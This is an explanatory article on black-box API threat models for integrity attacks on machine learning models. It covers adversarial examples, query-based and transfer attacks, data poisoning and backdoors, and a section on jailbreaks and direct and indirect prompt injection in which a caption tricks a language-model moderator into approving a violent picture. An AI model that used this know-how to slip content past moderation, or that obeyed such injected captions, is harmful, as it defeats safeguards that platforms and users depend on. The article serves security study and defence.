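# Black-Box API Access as a Threat Model for Integrity Attacks on Machine Learning Models

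## The attacker who can only send queries

Black-box API access is a threat model in which an attacker can send inputs to a machine learning model through an application programming interface (API) and see its outputs, but can't inspect the model, alter it or see its training data. Many commercial models are offered this way because the provider keeps the model on its own servers and sells only the answers. Some attackers with this access want to copy the model or find out whose records it was trained on. Others want to violate its integrity by making it give wrong answers that serve them, as when a spammer gets a message past a filter.

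Research on integrity attacks through an API has mostly dealt with classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and the class it picks is called the label. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which its makers tune on example data until most of the labels are correct. Most classifiers compute a confidence score for every class, usually numbers that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score.

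As a running example, suppose a company sells an image-moderation API to photo-sharing sites. A site sends a picture to the API, which sorts it into one of four classes (acceptable, violent, sexual, hateful), and the site blocks any picture that isn't classed as acceptable. For a photograph of a street fight, the scores might be 0.91 for violent, 0.06 for acceptable, 0.02 for hateful and 0.01 for sexual. The company charges $1 per 1,000 queries, and anyone with a payment card can open an account. The attacker wants to post a violent picture on one of these sites.

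### Goal, knowledge and capabilities

Calling a model secure makes sense only if you specify which attackers it is secure against. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of attacks on machine learning, starts from this point. The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research. A threat model describes the attacker by setting out what they want, what they know and what they can do.

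*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes two goals an attacker can have. Let *x* be the original picture, *δ* the attacker's change to it, and *f* the classifier. If the goal is untargeted, any wrong label will do, so *f*(*x* + *δ*) only has to differ from the true class. If the goal is targeted, the attacker needs one particular label. The goal for the violent picture is targeted because the attacker needs the label "acceptable". If the API labeled the picture hateful instead, that would be an error, but the site would still block it.

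The altered picture has to keep showing what the attacker wants people to see. A plain grey square would pass, but it would be useless to the attacker. Researchers express this requirement as a perturbation budget, *ε*: the size of the change *δ* must not exceed *ε* in some stated distance, or ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*. How much the attacker can change depends on the choice of distance as well as on *ε*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. One common distance, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value, so with *ε* = 8 the attacker may shift every value in the picture by 8. Another, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. With *ε* = 8 in that distance, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each value by only about 0.02. Both distances only roughly measure what a viewer would notice. For example, a slight crop changes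 most of a picture's values but very little of its content.

How should the attacker choose *δ*? With the parameters in hand there is a quick method, and it shows what the API attacker is missing. Let *J* be the cost, a number that grows as the model does worse at giving the picture its correct label. The gradient of *J* with respect to the picture is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per value, and each of them gives the rate at which the cost rises if that one value goes up a little. The fast gradient sign method, which Papernot and colleagues describe, takes a single step in the direction the gradient points:

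*x*\* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *y* is the correct label and *θ* is the model's parameters. Each value moves up or down by *ε*, whichever makes the model perform worse. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a model with nearly the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way. An altered input that a model misjudges is called an adversarial example, and the change is usually small. This version of the attack is untargeted, but attackers can adapt it to aim at a chosen class. An attacker with only API access can't evaluate the formula, because *θ* is on the provider's server.

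### The model as an oracle

The API attacker has an oracle, a term from cryptography for something that answers one kind of question and reveals nothing else about how it works. The classic example is the padding oracle, a server that decrypts incoming messages and responds differently when the filler at the end of a message is malformed. An attacker without the key sends altered copies of an encrypted message and watches which ones the server rejects. Each yes-or-no reply reveals little, but the attacker can work out the plaintext by combining many of them in a systematic search. The replies needn't be fully reliable, so long as they correlate with the truth.

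Papernot and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning. In their oracle attack, the adversary sends a model crafted inputs and observes the outputs. The attacker sends queries *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on, up to a query budget *Q*, and may choose each query based on all the earlier answers. The attacker then submits a final input *x*\*, which must lie within *ε* of the original picture and receive the label the attacker wants. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which is about detecting such query sequences, uses nearly the same description, with adaptive queries, visible outputs and a distance below a fixed *ε*. In the running example, a budget of 50,000 queries costs 50 dollars.

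The analogy with cryptography is imperfect in a way that favours the attacker. A codebreaker has to recover a secret, the plaintext or the key, more or less whole. An attacker on integrity only has to find one picture that the model misclassifies, and can do so without learning the model's parameters or understanding its behaviour in general.

### What an attacker can do and what an attacker knows

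People often use "black-box" to describe the access just set out, but the current reference taxonomy uses the term differently. That taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the attacker's capabilities and knowledge as separate dimensions of an attack. It lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models such as classifiers. Four are the ability to control one part of the system: the training data, the model's parameters, the test-time inputs or the source code. The fifth, "label limit", is really a restriction, under which the attacker can't choose the labels of planted training examples. The sixth is query access, the ability to submit queries and receive predictions, whether labels or confidences.

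A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (how the model's layers fit together) and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between.

An attacker's access to a model and knowledge of it can easily differ. If the moderation company built its classifier by adapting a model that anyone can download, an attacker who finds this out knows the architecture and has a fair idea of the parameters, but can still only send pictures to the service. This attacker has query access and grey-box knowledge. Suya and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that keeps its contents encrypted. The attacker can run as many queries as the hardware allows, but can't learn anything about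 the parameters by inspecting the enclave.

People confuse an attacker's knowledge with the attacker's access partly because the two usually go together. An outsider with only an account tends to know little about the model. Published definitions also blur the distinction. Vassilev and colleagues separate the two, yet explain black-box knowledge by saying that the adversary might have query access and no other information. Papernot and colleagues define black-box attacks in one place by the absence of knowledge about the model and in another by the capability to issue queries or collect data for a stand-in model. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defence for classifiers, defines the attacker's knowledge as the attacker's "access level" and describes black-box attackers both as knowing nothing about the model and as able only to send inputs and receive outputs.

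This difference changes how people classify attacks. Imagine an attacker who can query the moderation API and also has some of the pictures the company trained on. Papernot and colleagues count partial training data as white-box information, so by their definition this attacker is white-box, although their own table of attacks has black-box rows with access to training data. By NIST's definitions the attacker is grey-box, because the attacker's knowledge is more than minimal but less than full. Suya and colleagues would classify the same attacker as black-box, in the subgroup with the best data. A claim that a defence "withstands black-box attacks" may or may not cover this attacker, depending on which definitions its makers had in mind.

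The label "black-box" also leaves out what the interface returns. Some services return an explanation with each prediction, and the explanation can be the gradient itself. Such a service looks like a black box because its parameters stay secret, yet one query can reveal as much as a great many ordinary ones. If the model is linear, with output *w* · *x*, the gradient with respect to *x* is *w*, so a single query reveals the whole model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, report an earlier experiment in which copying a small neural network trained on MNIST to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, against 1,000 queries that returned labels. They therefore split "black-box" into model knowledge and interface disclosure. They write about attacks on privacy and on the secrecy of models, but the split seems right and also works for integrity attacks.

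Black-box attacks are often called the realistic ones. Vassilev and colleagues call them the most practical, because they assume no knowledge of the system and rely on interfaces that exist for normal use. *Divided We Fall* overstates the case by claiming that real adversaries can't get white-box access at all. Papernot and colleagues had already pointed out that companies compress models and ship them on smartphones, where someone may reverse-engineer them. The argument from practicality also supports only half of the black-box assumption. It's realistic that an attacker has to go through the public interface, but much less obvious that the attacker has learned nothing from job adverts, documentation or published models.

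### Where black-box attackers differ

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by what is available to the attacker. Their first axis is whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt. A malware writer, for example, may have no way to test the malware against a victim's detector before deploying it. Other attackers can query the target and adjust their attack, limited by the provider's rate caps, the cost of queries and the fear of discovery.

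In the running example, the attacker opens an account with the company and tests pictures there before uploading anything to the photo-sharing site. Selling only to vetted customers would mostly close this route, but the attacker could still upload pictures to the site and see which ones appear. The site would then serve as a slow oracle, and each failed attempt would put the attacker's account there at risk.

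The second axis is what the API returns. Suya and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A hard label gives only the chosen class, as when a face-recognition check reports just a match or a mismatch. Top-k scores give the confidences for the k most likely classes, and full scores give them for all classes. An attacker who receives full scores can derive the other two and ignore the extra information, so in principle a more detailed answer never leaves the attacker worse off.

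Real moderation services don't fit these grades neatly. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a service that rates how likely an image is to fall into each of five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence, racy), using five values from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google Cloud suggests that a customer might have people review only the images rated "possible" or higher. These ratings give an attacker more information than a label but less than a numerical score. A change to the image that slightly lowers the model's confidence doesn't affect the answer unless the confidence crosses the threshold between two ratings. An older Google Cloud reference page still lists a numerical confidence between 0 and 1 for the adult category, but marks it obsolete.

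Amazon's equivalent returns a numeric confidence with each moderation label and, by default, returns only labels at 50 percent or above, according to AWS's *API ModerationLabel* documentation. The caller can set this threshold in the request, and so has some control over how much the answer contains. For general image labels, AWS lets the caller set the maximum number of labels and returns those with the highest confidence, which is effectively a top-k interface.

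| Grade of answer | What one query returns | A realistic service | Where the example comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | The chosen class | A face-recognition check that reports match or mismatch | Suya and colleagues |
| Likelihood in words (between label and score) | One of five words per category | Google's SafeSearch moderation | Google Cloud |
| Top-k scores | The k likeliest classes with their confidences | Amazon's general image labelling, where the caller sets k | AWS |
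| Full scores | A confidence for every class | An image-moderation API with four classes that reports all four scores | The hypothetical running example |

These grades differ widely in how much information an answer can carry. A hard label from four classes carries at most 2 bits. Five categories with five possible words each allow 3,125 different answers, or at most about 11.6 bits. Four scores with several decimal places can carry still more. The answer to a typical picture is predictable enough to carry far less than these limits. Numerical scores are useful to an attacker mainly because they can reveal the effect of small changes. If a small change raises the score for "acceptable" from 0.06 to 0.07, the attacker can tell that it helped, while a hard label would have stayed "violent".

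The remaining axes concern the attacker's own resources. Suya and colleagues measure the quality of the attacker's data by whether its inputs and labels overlap with the target's training data not at all, partly or completely. They compare distributions, so an attacker whose pictures come from the same kind of source as the company's has complete overlap without holding any of the company's files. For the moderation API, partial overlap seems most likely. Photographs of every sort are easy to find, but the company's rules for what counts as "violent" are not public, and an attacker who guesses at the labels will get some of the borderline ones wrong.

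The quantity of data is a separate matter. Suya and colleagues propose dividing attackers by whether they have enough data to train a useful model of their own, but leave the exact threshold open because "useful" depends on the application. Attackers can also get data from each other. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how attackers might cooperate, observes that someone searching for an adversarial example usually discards the queries and answers they gathered, although these would be valuable to someone else trying to imitate the model. The first attacker could sell them, or the two could share the cost of the queries. The amount a provider sees one customer spend would then be a poor guide to how much data any one attacker has.

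The last question is whether similar models are already public. Suya and colleagues treat this as a sub-axis because it complicates the other two. An attacker who downloads a ready-made image-moderation model may own no data, but if the model was trained on pictures much like the company's, the attacker benefits indirectly from that training data. They classify such an attacker as having no data of their own, but grade the quality of the attacker's data by what the downloaded model was trained on. Access to such a model can matter much more than the price of queries. The company can change what its API returns, but it can't control which models other people publish.

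### What query access leaves out

An attacker with ordinary query access can't read gradients, except from services that return them as explanations. The attacker can manipulate the model's inputs but can't change its parameters, source code, or training data. This last limit rules out a large family of integrity attacks, in which someone plants examples in the training set so that a trigger makes the finished model misbehave.

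The attacker may not even fully control the input. Papernot and colleagues separate attackers who set the values the model receives from those who reach it only through a processing pipeline. If the moderation company shrinks and recompresses every picture before classifying it, the attacker's changes to individual pixels have to survive that processing.

These exclusions depend on the provider's practices. If the company saves customers' pictures and retrains on them every month, a query made today becomes a training example next month, which gives the attacker a little control over the training data. Papernot and colleagues warn that when a system keeps learning after deployment, an adversary can slowly shift the model through the inputs it receives. They note that such attacks are common in spam and intrusion detection.

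Fine-tuning endpoints give customers more control than query access does. Some providers, mostly of language models, let customers upload examples and train a customised version of the model through the same kind of web interface that handles ordinary queries. Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning APIs as a form of model control, in the same entry as openly downloadable weights, because the customer can modify the parameters, even though the customer never sees them. "Black-box" may still describe what the customer knows, but a provider that plans only for query access underestimates what an attacker can do.

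## How an integrity violation is defined

An integrity attack makes a model produce wrong answers that serve the attacker. Researchers use different rules for which wrong answers count and what an answer must differ from to be wrong, so the same experiment can give very different success rates under different definitions.

### False negatives and false positives

One early definition comes from research on spam filters and intrusion detectors. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classify attacks along three axes, extending their 2006 taxonomy. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave the trained classifier unchanged and look for inputs it gets wrong. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks, for which any input from a broad class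 will do. The third axis is the type of security violation, either integrity or availability.

"Targeted" means something different here than in research on adversarial examples, where a targeted attack must produce one particular label. Suppose an attacker wants one specific violent picture to get any label except "violent". Barreno and colleagues would call this attack targeted, but Suya and colleagues would call it untargeted.

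For the security axis, Barreno and colleagues assume a classifier with two classes, harmful and benign, and call the harmful class positive. A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier passes, and a false positive is a benign input that it blocks. Integrity attacks work through false negatives, as when a virus gets past a scanner. Availability attacks deny people the normal use of the system, usually through false positives. An attacker can also deny service without causing any misclassification, for example by sending a spam filter so many emails with images that its slow image analysis delays the rest of the mail.

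They leave classifiers with more than two classes to future work, but remark that most systems in practice make one basic distinction. For the photo-sharing site, the distinction is between "acceptable" and everything else, so a violent picture classified as "hateful" isn't a false negative.

### The exploratory game

Barreno and colleagues also describe attacks as a game between a defender and an attacker. When the attacker can't touch the training data, the game goes like this:

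1. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, a method for turning a set of examples into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure *A* for producing the inputs that the classifier will face.
3. The defender draws a training set *X* from a fixed distribution, which may be unknown, and trains the classifier *f* = *H*(*X*).
4. The attacker runs *A*, using whatever information about *X* and *f* is available, and gets a distribution of inputs.
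5. The evaluation set *E* is a sample from that distribution, and the outcome of the game is the total cost:

∑ *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*), summed over all pairs (*x*, *y*) in *E*

Here *C* is the defender's loss when input *x*, whose true label is *y*, receives the label *f*(*x*). Barreno and colleagues mostly assume that the defender's loss is the attacker's gain, though their argument doesn't depend on it. *C* is high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack.

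If *C* is 1 for every violent picture that passes and 0 otherwise, and 37 of 100 violent pictures pass, the total cost is 37 and the attack success rate is 37%. But the cost can vary between inputs, which the success rate doesn't reflect. For example, a spam message that passes the filter counts as a success even if the spammer disguised it so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

An attacker with query access uses it in step 4. In step 2, this attacker committed to a search procedure rather than a particular input, and the procedure can use *f* as an oracle that returns labels. Barreno and colleagues call this a probing attack. They add that an attacker who knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may find high-cost inputs without probing.

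The total cost includes only the inputs in *E*, not the queries used to find them. An attacker who tests 50,000 pictures through a private account before posting one scores the same as an attacker who guesses right the first time. To represent the price of queries or the risk of detection, a tester has to limit *A* with a query budget.

### Outputs that serve the attacker

Two later definitions don't mention false negatives. Papernot and colleagues define integrity attacks as those that induce "particular outputs or behaviors of the adversary's choosing". In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to perform poorly against its intended objectives and produce predictions that match the adversary's objective.

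NIST's definition is narrower in that the system has to misperform. Suppose the attacker crops a picture until no violence is left in it, and the API returns "acceptable". The attacker chose that output, so a literal reader of Papernot and colleagues could call this an integrity attack. It isn't one under NIST's definition, because the output is correct for the cropped picture.

Papernot and colleagues give false positives in face recognition as an example of an integrity attack. A positive in face recognition is a match, so a false positive is an impostor whom the system accepts. Barreno and colleagues would call this a false negative because a harmful input gets through, so the two accounts are consistent.

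The definitions conflict over a merchant who wants a spam filter to block a rival's legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues mention a version in which the merchant wants web traffic to a competitor's shop blocked as an intrusion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up from the same research group, describes a business owner who wants to stop a competitor from receiving orders by email. This paper has the same title as the NIST report.

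Under Barreno and colleagues' definition, the merchant's attack is clearly an availability attack because the filter blocks benign mail. Huang and colleagues redefine availability attacks as those that cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable. A filter that loses one company's mail is still usable, so on a strict reading the merchant commits neither an integrity nor an availability violation. But Huang and colleagues don't apply their definition strictly, since they later class an attack on a single email as an availability attack.

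The merchant's attack violates integrity as Papernot and colleagues define it, because it induces a chosen output, "spam". But they also classify an attack under availability if it aims to prevent access to meaningful outputs or to features of the system, and mail delivery is such a feature. I think this conflict can be resolved using their remark that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the whole system.

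The attack then violates both the integrity of the filter and the availability of the mail service. Their example of a self-driving car also involves both violations. An input that makes the car's vision system call for an emergency stop produces a wrong output chosen by the attacker. According to Papernot and colleagues in the 2018 version of the survey, it can also deny the owner the use of the car.

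The merchant's attack also fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation, since the filter misperforms and its prediction serves the merchant. But it fits NIST's definition of an availability breakdown too, interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a service. For training-time attacks, Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, generally class those that degrade a model on all inputs as availability attacks and those that change its answers on a few chosen inputs as integrity attacks. Applying that distinction here, blocking one rival's mail violates integrity and blocking everyone's mail violates availability. Barreno and colleagues sort attacks by the direction of the error, whereas NIST sorts them more by how many inputs they affect.

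Query access alone would not help the merchant much. The merchant can find out which phrases the filter blocks, but has no control over what the rival writes. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning components, and suspect that attackers who only want to deny service have easier ways to do it.

A tester can still alter spam so that a filter lets it through and legitimate messages so that the filter blocks them, and then the definition of an integrity violation affects the result. In this invented example, the tester attacks two filters with 100 altered messages of each kind.

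| Result | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages that pass, out of 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Legitimate messages that the filter blocks, out of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Success rate if only false negatives count | 40% | 30% |
| Success rate if both kinds of error count | 55% | 60% |

Filter B is more robust by Barreno and colleagues' definition, but less robust if any wrong output that serves an attacker counts as an integrity violation. The broader definition seems better for a threat model, because the merchant is a real attacker too. But a single combined rate doesn't show which attacker a filter resists, so testers should report a separate rate for each direction.

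### What the answer has to differ from

A tester needs a rule for deciding whether each altered input counts as a successful attack. If *f*(*x*′) is the model's label for an altered input *x*′, an untargeted attack succeeds when *f*(*x*′) differs from some reference label, and a targeted attack succeeds when *f*(*x*′) is the label the attacker wants. The two success rates can differ widely. For example, if an attacker wants 100 violent pictures to pass a content filter, and 80 get a wrong label but 50 of those are labeled "hateful", the untargeted success rate is 80% but at most 30% of the pictures pass.

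The reference label can be the true label of the original input, the true label of the altered input, or the label the model gave before the attack. In the exploratory game, *y* is the true label of the altered input, which is the one the classifier receives. In their 2018 version, Papernot and colleagues use the model's earlier label and count an untargeted attack as successful if the new label differs from it. They start from inputs that the model classifies correctly, so the earlier label is also the true label of the original.

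Without that restriction, the criteria can give different results for the same attack. Suppose a tester takes 100 borderline pictures, all of them violent by the company's rules. The API correctly blocks 60 and wrongly passes 40. The tester then runs an attack that tries only to change the API's answer. Afterwards the API passes 30 of the 60 pictures it used to block, and blocks 5 of the 40 it used to pass. Human reviewers find that 10 of the 30 newly passed pictures are now too blurred to show any violence, and that the other 90 pictures are still violent.

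| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The answer differs from the original's true label | 65 of 100 | 65% |
| The answer differs from the altered picture's true label | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| The answer differs from the API's earlier answer | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| The API blocked the original and now passes a picture that is still violent | 20 of 60 | 33% |

The 65% includes 35 pictures that the API would have passed without any attack. The 35% includes five cases in which the attack corrected the API's mistake, a result no attacker would want. The last row is the best of the four for measuring what an attack adds. The site's owner may care more about the 55%, because a violent picture does the same harm whether or not anyone altered it.

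Most experiments have no human reviewers, so researchers keep the perturbation budget small and assume that a small change leaves the true label the same. This assumption is usually reasonable for images, but less so for text. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", rearranged into a warning, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only records which words occur measures no change between the two, so it gives them the same label. If the pitch is spam and the warning isn't, the filter must be wrong about one of them.

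Some inputs, such as random noise, have no true label, but a classifier still assigns them a class, sometimes with high confidence. Papernot and colleagues consider the security consequences minor, because people wouldn't put noise in any of the classes. An attacker gains nothing if the moderation API labels noise "acceptable".

Checking only the label can also miss a successful attack. Papernot and colleagues point out that an intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, so an attacker can prevent the alarm by lowering the confidence. If the photo-sharing site blocks pictures only when the score for "violent" is above 0.6, an attack that lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.55 has succeeded, even though "violent" is still the most likely class.

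Similar choices arise when a system has a middle category. Huang and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter that sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. For their attacks, they plotted both the rate at which the filter marked legitimate messages as spam and the higher rate at which it marked them as either spam or unsure. The relevant rate depends on whether the user ever looks at the unsure folder.

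### Attacks on the training data

Integrity attacks can also take place before the model is finished. In the causative version of the game, the attacker chooses a second procedure, which influences the distribution that the training set comes from, and so can shape *f* itself as well as the inputs it receives. This is called poisoning. The rearranged sales pitch comes from an example in which a spammer sends the harmless version first, the filter learns to treat those words as innocent, and the spam then gets through.

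A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch in the corner, to some of the training images and gives those images a chosen label. The model learns to assign that label to any image with the patch. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test inputs. The model can behave normally on inputs without the patch, so a tester who only sends queries may never find the backdoor.

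Query access alone doesn't normally permit any of this, because the defender has already trained *f* by the time the attacker sends a query in step 4. The exception is a service that retrains on its users' queries.

How much control an attacker gains from retraining depends partly on how many of the training examples they supply. Barreno and colleagues report a theoretical result by Kearns and Li that an attacker who fully controls a share of at least *e*/(1 + *e*) of the training examples can in general prevent the learner from getting its error rate down to *e*. For an error rate of 10%, that share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If the moderation company has a million pictures of its own and adds every customer query to them, an attacker needs 100,000 queries to supply that share, at a cost of $100. That share is for reducing the model's overall accuracy. According to Vassilev and colleagues,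 an attacker who also controls the labels may need only several poisoned examples to change the answer for a few chosen inputs.

The company has the most control over that last condition. If its staff label the new pictures by hand, the attacker chooses the pictures but not the labels, which makes poisoning harder but not impossible. The attacker supplies the labels too if the company accepts corrections from customers through a "report a mistake" button.

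The speed of the attack also matters. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a detector of unusual network traffic that its operators retrained every week. The attacker added gradually increasing amounts of traffic, so the detector came to treat large volumes as normal and later missed a flood meant to knock a service offline. When the added traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the share of floods that the detector missed rose significantly within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks to work but was harder to notice.

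Attackers have tried this on real services. Vassilev and colleagues report that some sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would get through. In another case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. Both attacks relied on the provider continuing to update the model with new samples. A provider that wants to assume attackers have only query access therefore has to keep customers' inputs out of its training data, or at least check them first.

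### Generative models and misuse

Generative models, which produce text or images instead of choosing a class, don't fit these definitions as neatly. Vassilev and colleagues give them a separate taxonomy. Its definition of an integrity violation is almost the same, with "output" in place of "predictions", but it adds an objective called misuse enablement. Here the attacker tries to get around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use, such as those meant to stop it from producing harmful material.

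NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's user to get around restrictions on its outputs, and so treats it as misuse. Prompt injection is a broader technique that exploits how applications built on language models usually combine the developer's instructions and untrusted text from other people into a single input. The attacker puts instructions into the untrusted text. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if a third party plants the instructions in a web page, document or email that the system later reads.

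Suppose the moderation company replaces its classifier with a language model that reads each picture and its caption and writes a verdict. A customer who gets the model to explain something it should refuse to explain is enabling misuse. Someone who uploads a violent picture to the photo-sharing site, with a caption that tricks the model into ruling it acceptable, is violating integrity, because the site relies on a verdict that is wrong.

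The distinction makes sense because the two kinds of attack harm different people. In an integrity attack, someone other than the attacker usually relies on the bad output. Vassilev and colleagues mention false summaries, hidden sources and recommendations for fraudulent products. They note that the victim of indirect prompt injection is often the system's main user. In a jailbreak, the attacker reads the output and wants it to be accurate. A tester who measured integrity by counting false statements would therefore record no error for a fully successful jailbreak.

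Still, the definitions overlap. If the owner trained the model to refuse certain requests, refusing them is one of its intended objectives. A jailbreak makes the model misperform against that objective and produce what the attacker wants, which NIST calls an integrity violation. NIST's own usage isn't strict either, since it also lists jailbreaking as a technique for integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection. Classifying attacks by technique is therefore unreliable. NIST's index places prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, and only the attacker's goal determines which applies in a particular case.

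Direct prompt injection requires only the ability to send queries, while indirect prompt injection requires resource control, which NIST lists as a separate capability. Resource control means the attacker can change material the model will read while it's running. An attacker with this capability may not have an account with the provider and may never see what the model returns.

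## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

An attacker with only API access can't apply the fast gradient sign method to the target model, but can apply it to a different model and send the altered picture to the target, hoping it fools both. Researchers call this a transfer attack and the attacker's own model a substitute or surrogate. Adversarial examples transfer often enough that some attackers need no queries before the final attempt, so a violent picture prepared this way can reach the moderation API just once, like any other upload.

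### Why adversarial examples transfer

Models trained for the same task tend to be sensitive to the same changes in their inputs. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out how much of an attack's effect carries over from one model to another. Let ∇*J* be the gradient of the target's cost with respect to the picture, and ∇*Ĵ* the same gradient for the substitute. The attacker can compute only ∇*Ĵ*, and takes a step of ℓ2 length *ε* in that direction. If the target's cost is close to linear over that distance, it rises by

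Δ*J* ≈ *ε* · (∇*Ĵ* · ∇*J*) / ‖∇*Ĵ*‖₂ = *ε* · ‖∇*J*‖₂ · cos *φ*

where *φ* is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker steps along ∇*J* itself, so the cosine is 1 and the cost rises by *ε*‖∇*J*‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that a transfer attack keeps.

Even a small cosine helps the attacker a lot. For an image with 150,528 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with the target's gradient, which is why random noise rarely fools a classifier. A substitute whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's does almost 40 times better than noise.

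Demontis and colleagues find that three factors govern transfer. The formula contains two of them: the size of the target's gradient, which depends on the target alone, and the alignment between the target's gradient and the substitute's. The third is how much the substitute's loss at a given input would vary if the attacker retrained the substitute on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, the attack probably exploits a quirk of that particular substitute, which the target is unlikely to share.

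The experiments used classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each substitute from 5,900 others, and the attacker never queried the target. Each type of classifier had a simple version and a complex one, which differed mostly in how strongly training penalised complexity. Attacks prepared on the simple substitutes transferred better on average, and they worked about as well when those substitutes were trained on only 1,180 images. However, these attacks need larger, more visible changes to the images. The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

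These were small models with two classes, and the comparison of simple with complex models holds only within one type of learning algorithm, so a very simple model isn't necessarily the best substitute for a large neural network. Attackers also can't measure the alignment directly, because they would need the target's gradient. A provider has its own model and can download the public ones, so it can calculate the alignment quickly, without running any attack.

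### A substitute trained on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first demonstration of an attack on a remotely hosted neural network by someone with no knowledge of its parameters or training data. Their attacker sees only hard labels and builds a substitute in five steps:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
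2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record the labels.
4. Train the substitute on these labeled inputs.
5. Add a slightly altered copy of every input to the set, then go back to step 3.

The altered copy in step 5 is *x* + *λ* · sign(∇ₓ*F*c(*x*)), where *F*c is the substitute's confidence in the class the target assigned to *x* and *λ* is a small step size. This moves each input in a direction where the substitute's output changes quickly and another label from the target is most informative. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from it. After a few rounds, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on the substitute, for instance with the fast gradient sign method, and submits them to the target.

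In "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning", Papernot and colleagues ran their main test on MetaMind, an online service that trained image classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to their own account, and 36 hours later MetaMind returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They couldn't see its architecture or parameters, and the API returned only labels. They then trained two substitutes, one starting from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples prepared on the first substitute and 78.72% of those prepared on the second.

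The set of inputs doubles in every round, so *n* starting images need *n* · 2^*ρ* queries after *ρ* rounds. Papernot and colleagues give 6,400 queries for the 100 hand-drawn digits after six rounds. By the same formula, the 150 test images needed 9,600. Papernot and colleagues later reduced the number of queries by adding copies of only a random selection of inputs in the later rounds, and attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

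| Target | Starting images | Queries | Examples the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 MNIST test images | 9,600 (by the formula) | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 MNIST test images | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 MNIST test images | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google, with fewer copies per round | 100 MNIST test images | 2,000 | 97.72% |

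The Amazon and Google results in the table used logistic regression, a very simple classifier, as the substitute. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which probably explains part of the 96.19%. Papernot and colleagues ignored the confidence scores that Amazon's API returned, so hiding them doesn't stop this attack.

These figures were striking in 2016, but they are weak evidence about attacks on a modern image API. The attack could change each pixel by up to *ε* = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 on the 0 to 255 scale. A digit stays readable after such a change, but the change would be obvious in a photograph. Any wrong digit counted as a success, and the MetaMind model already got about 5% of unaltered digits wrong. According to Suya and colleagues, training a substitute in this way also fails on complex image classification tasks. They mention a newer method that needs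 no starting data, but it takes at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. Those queries would cost at least $4,000 at the moderation company's prices.

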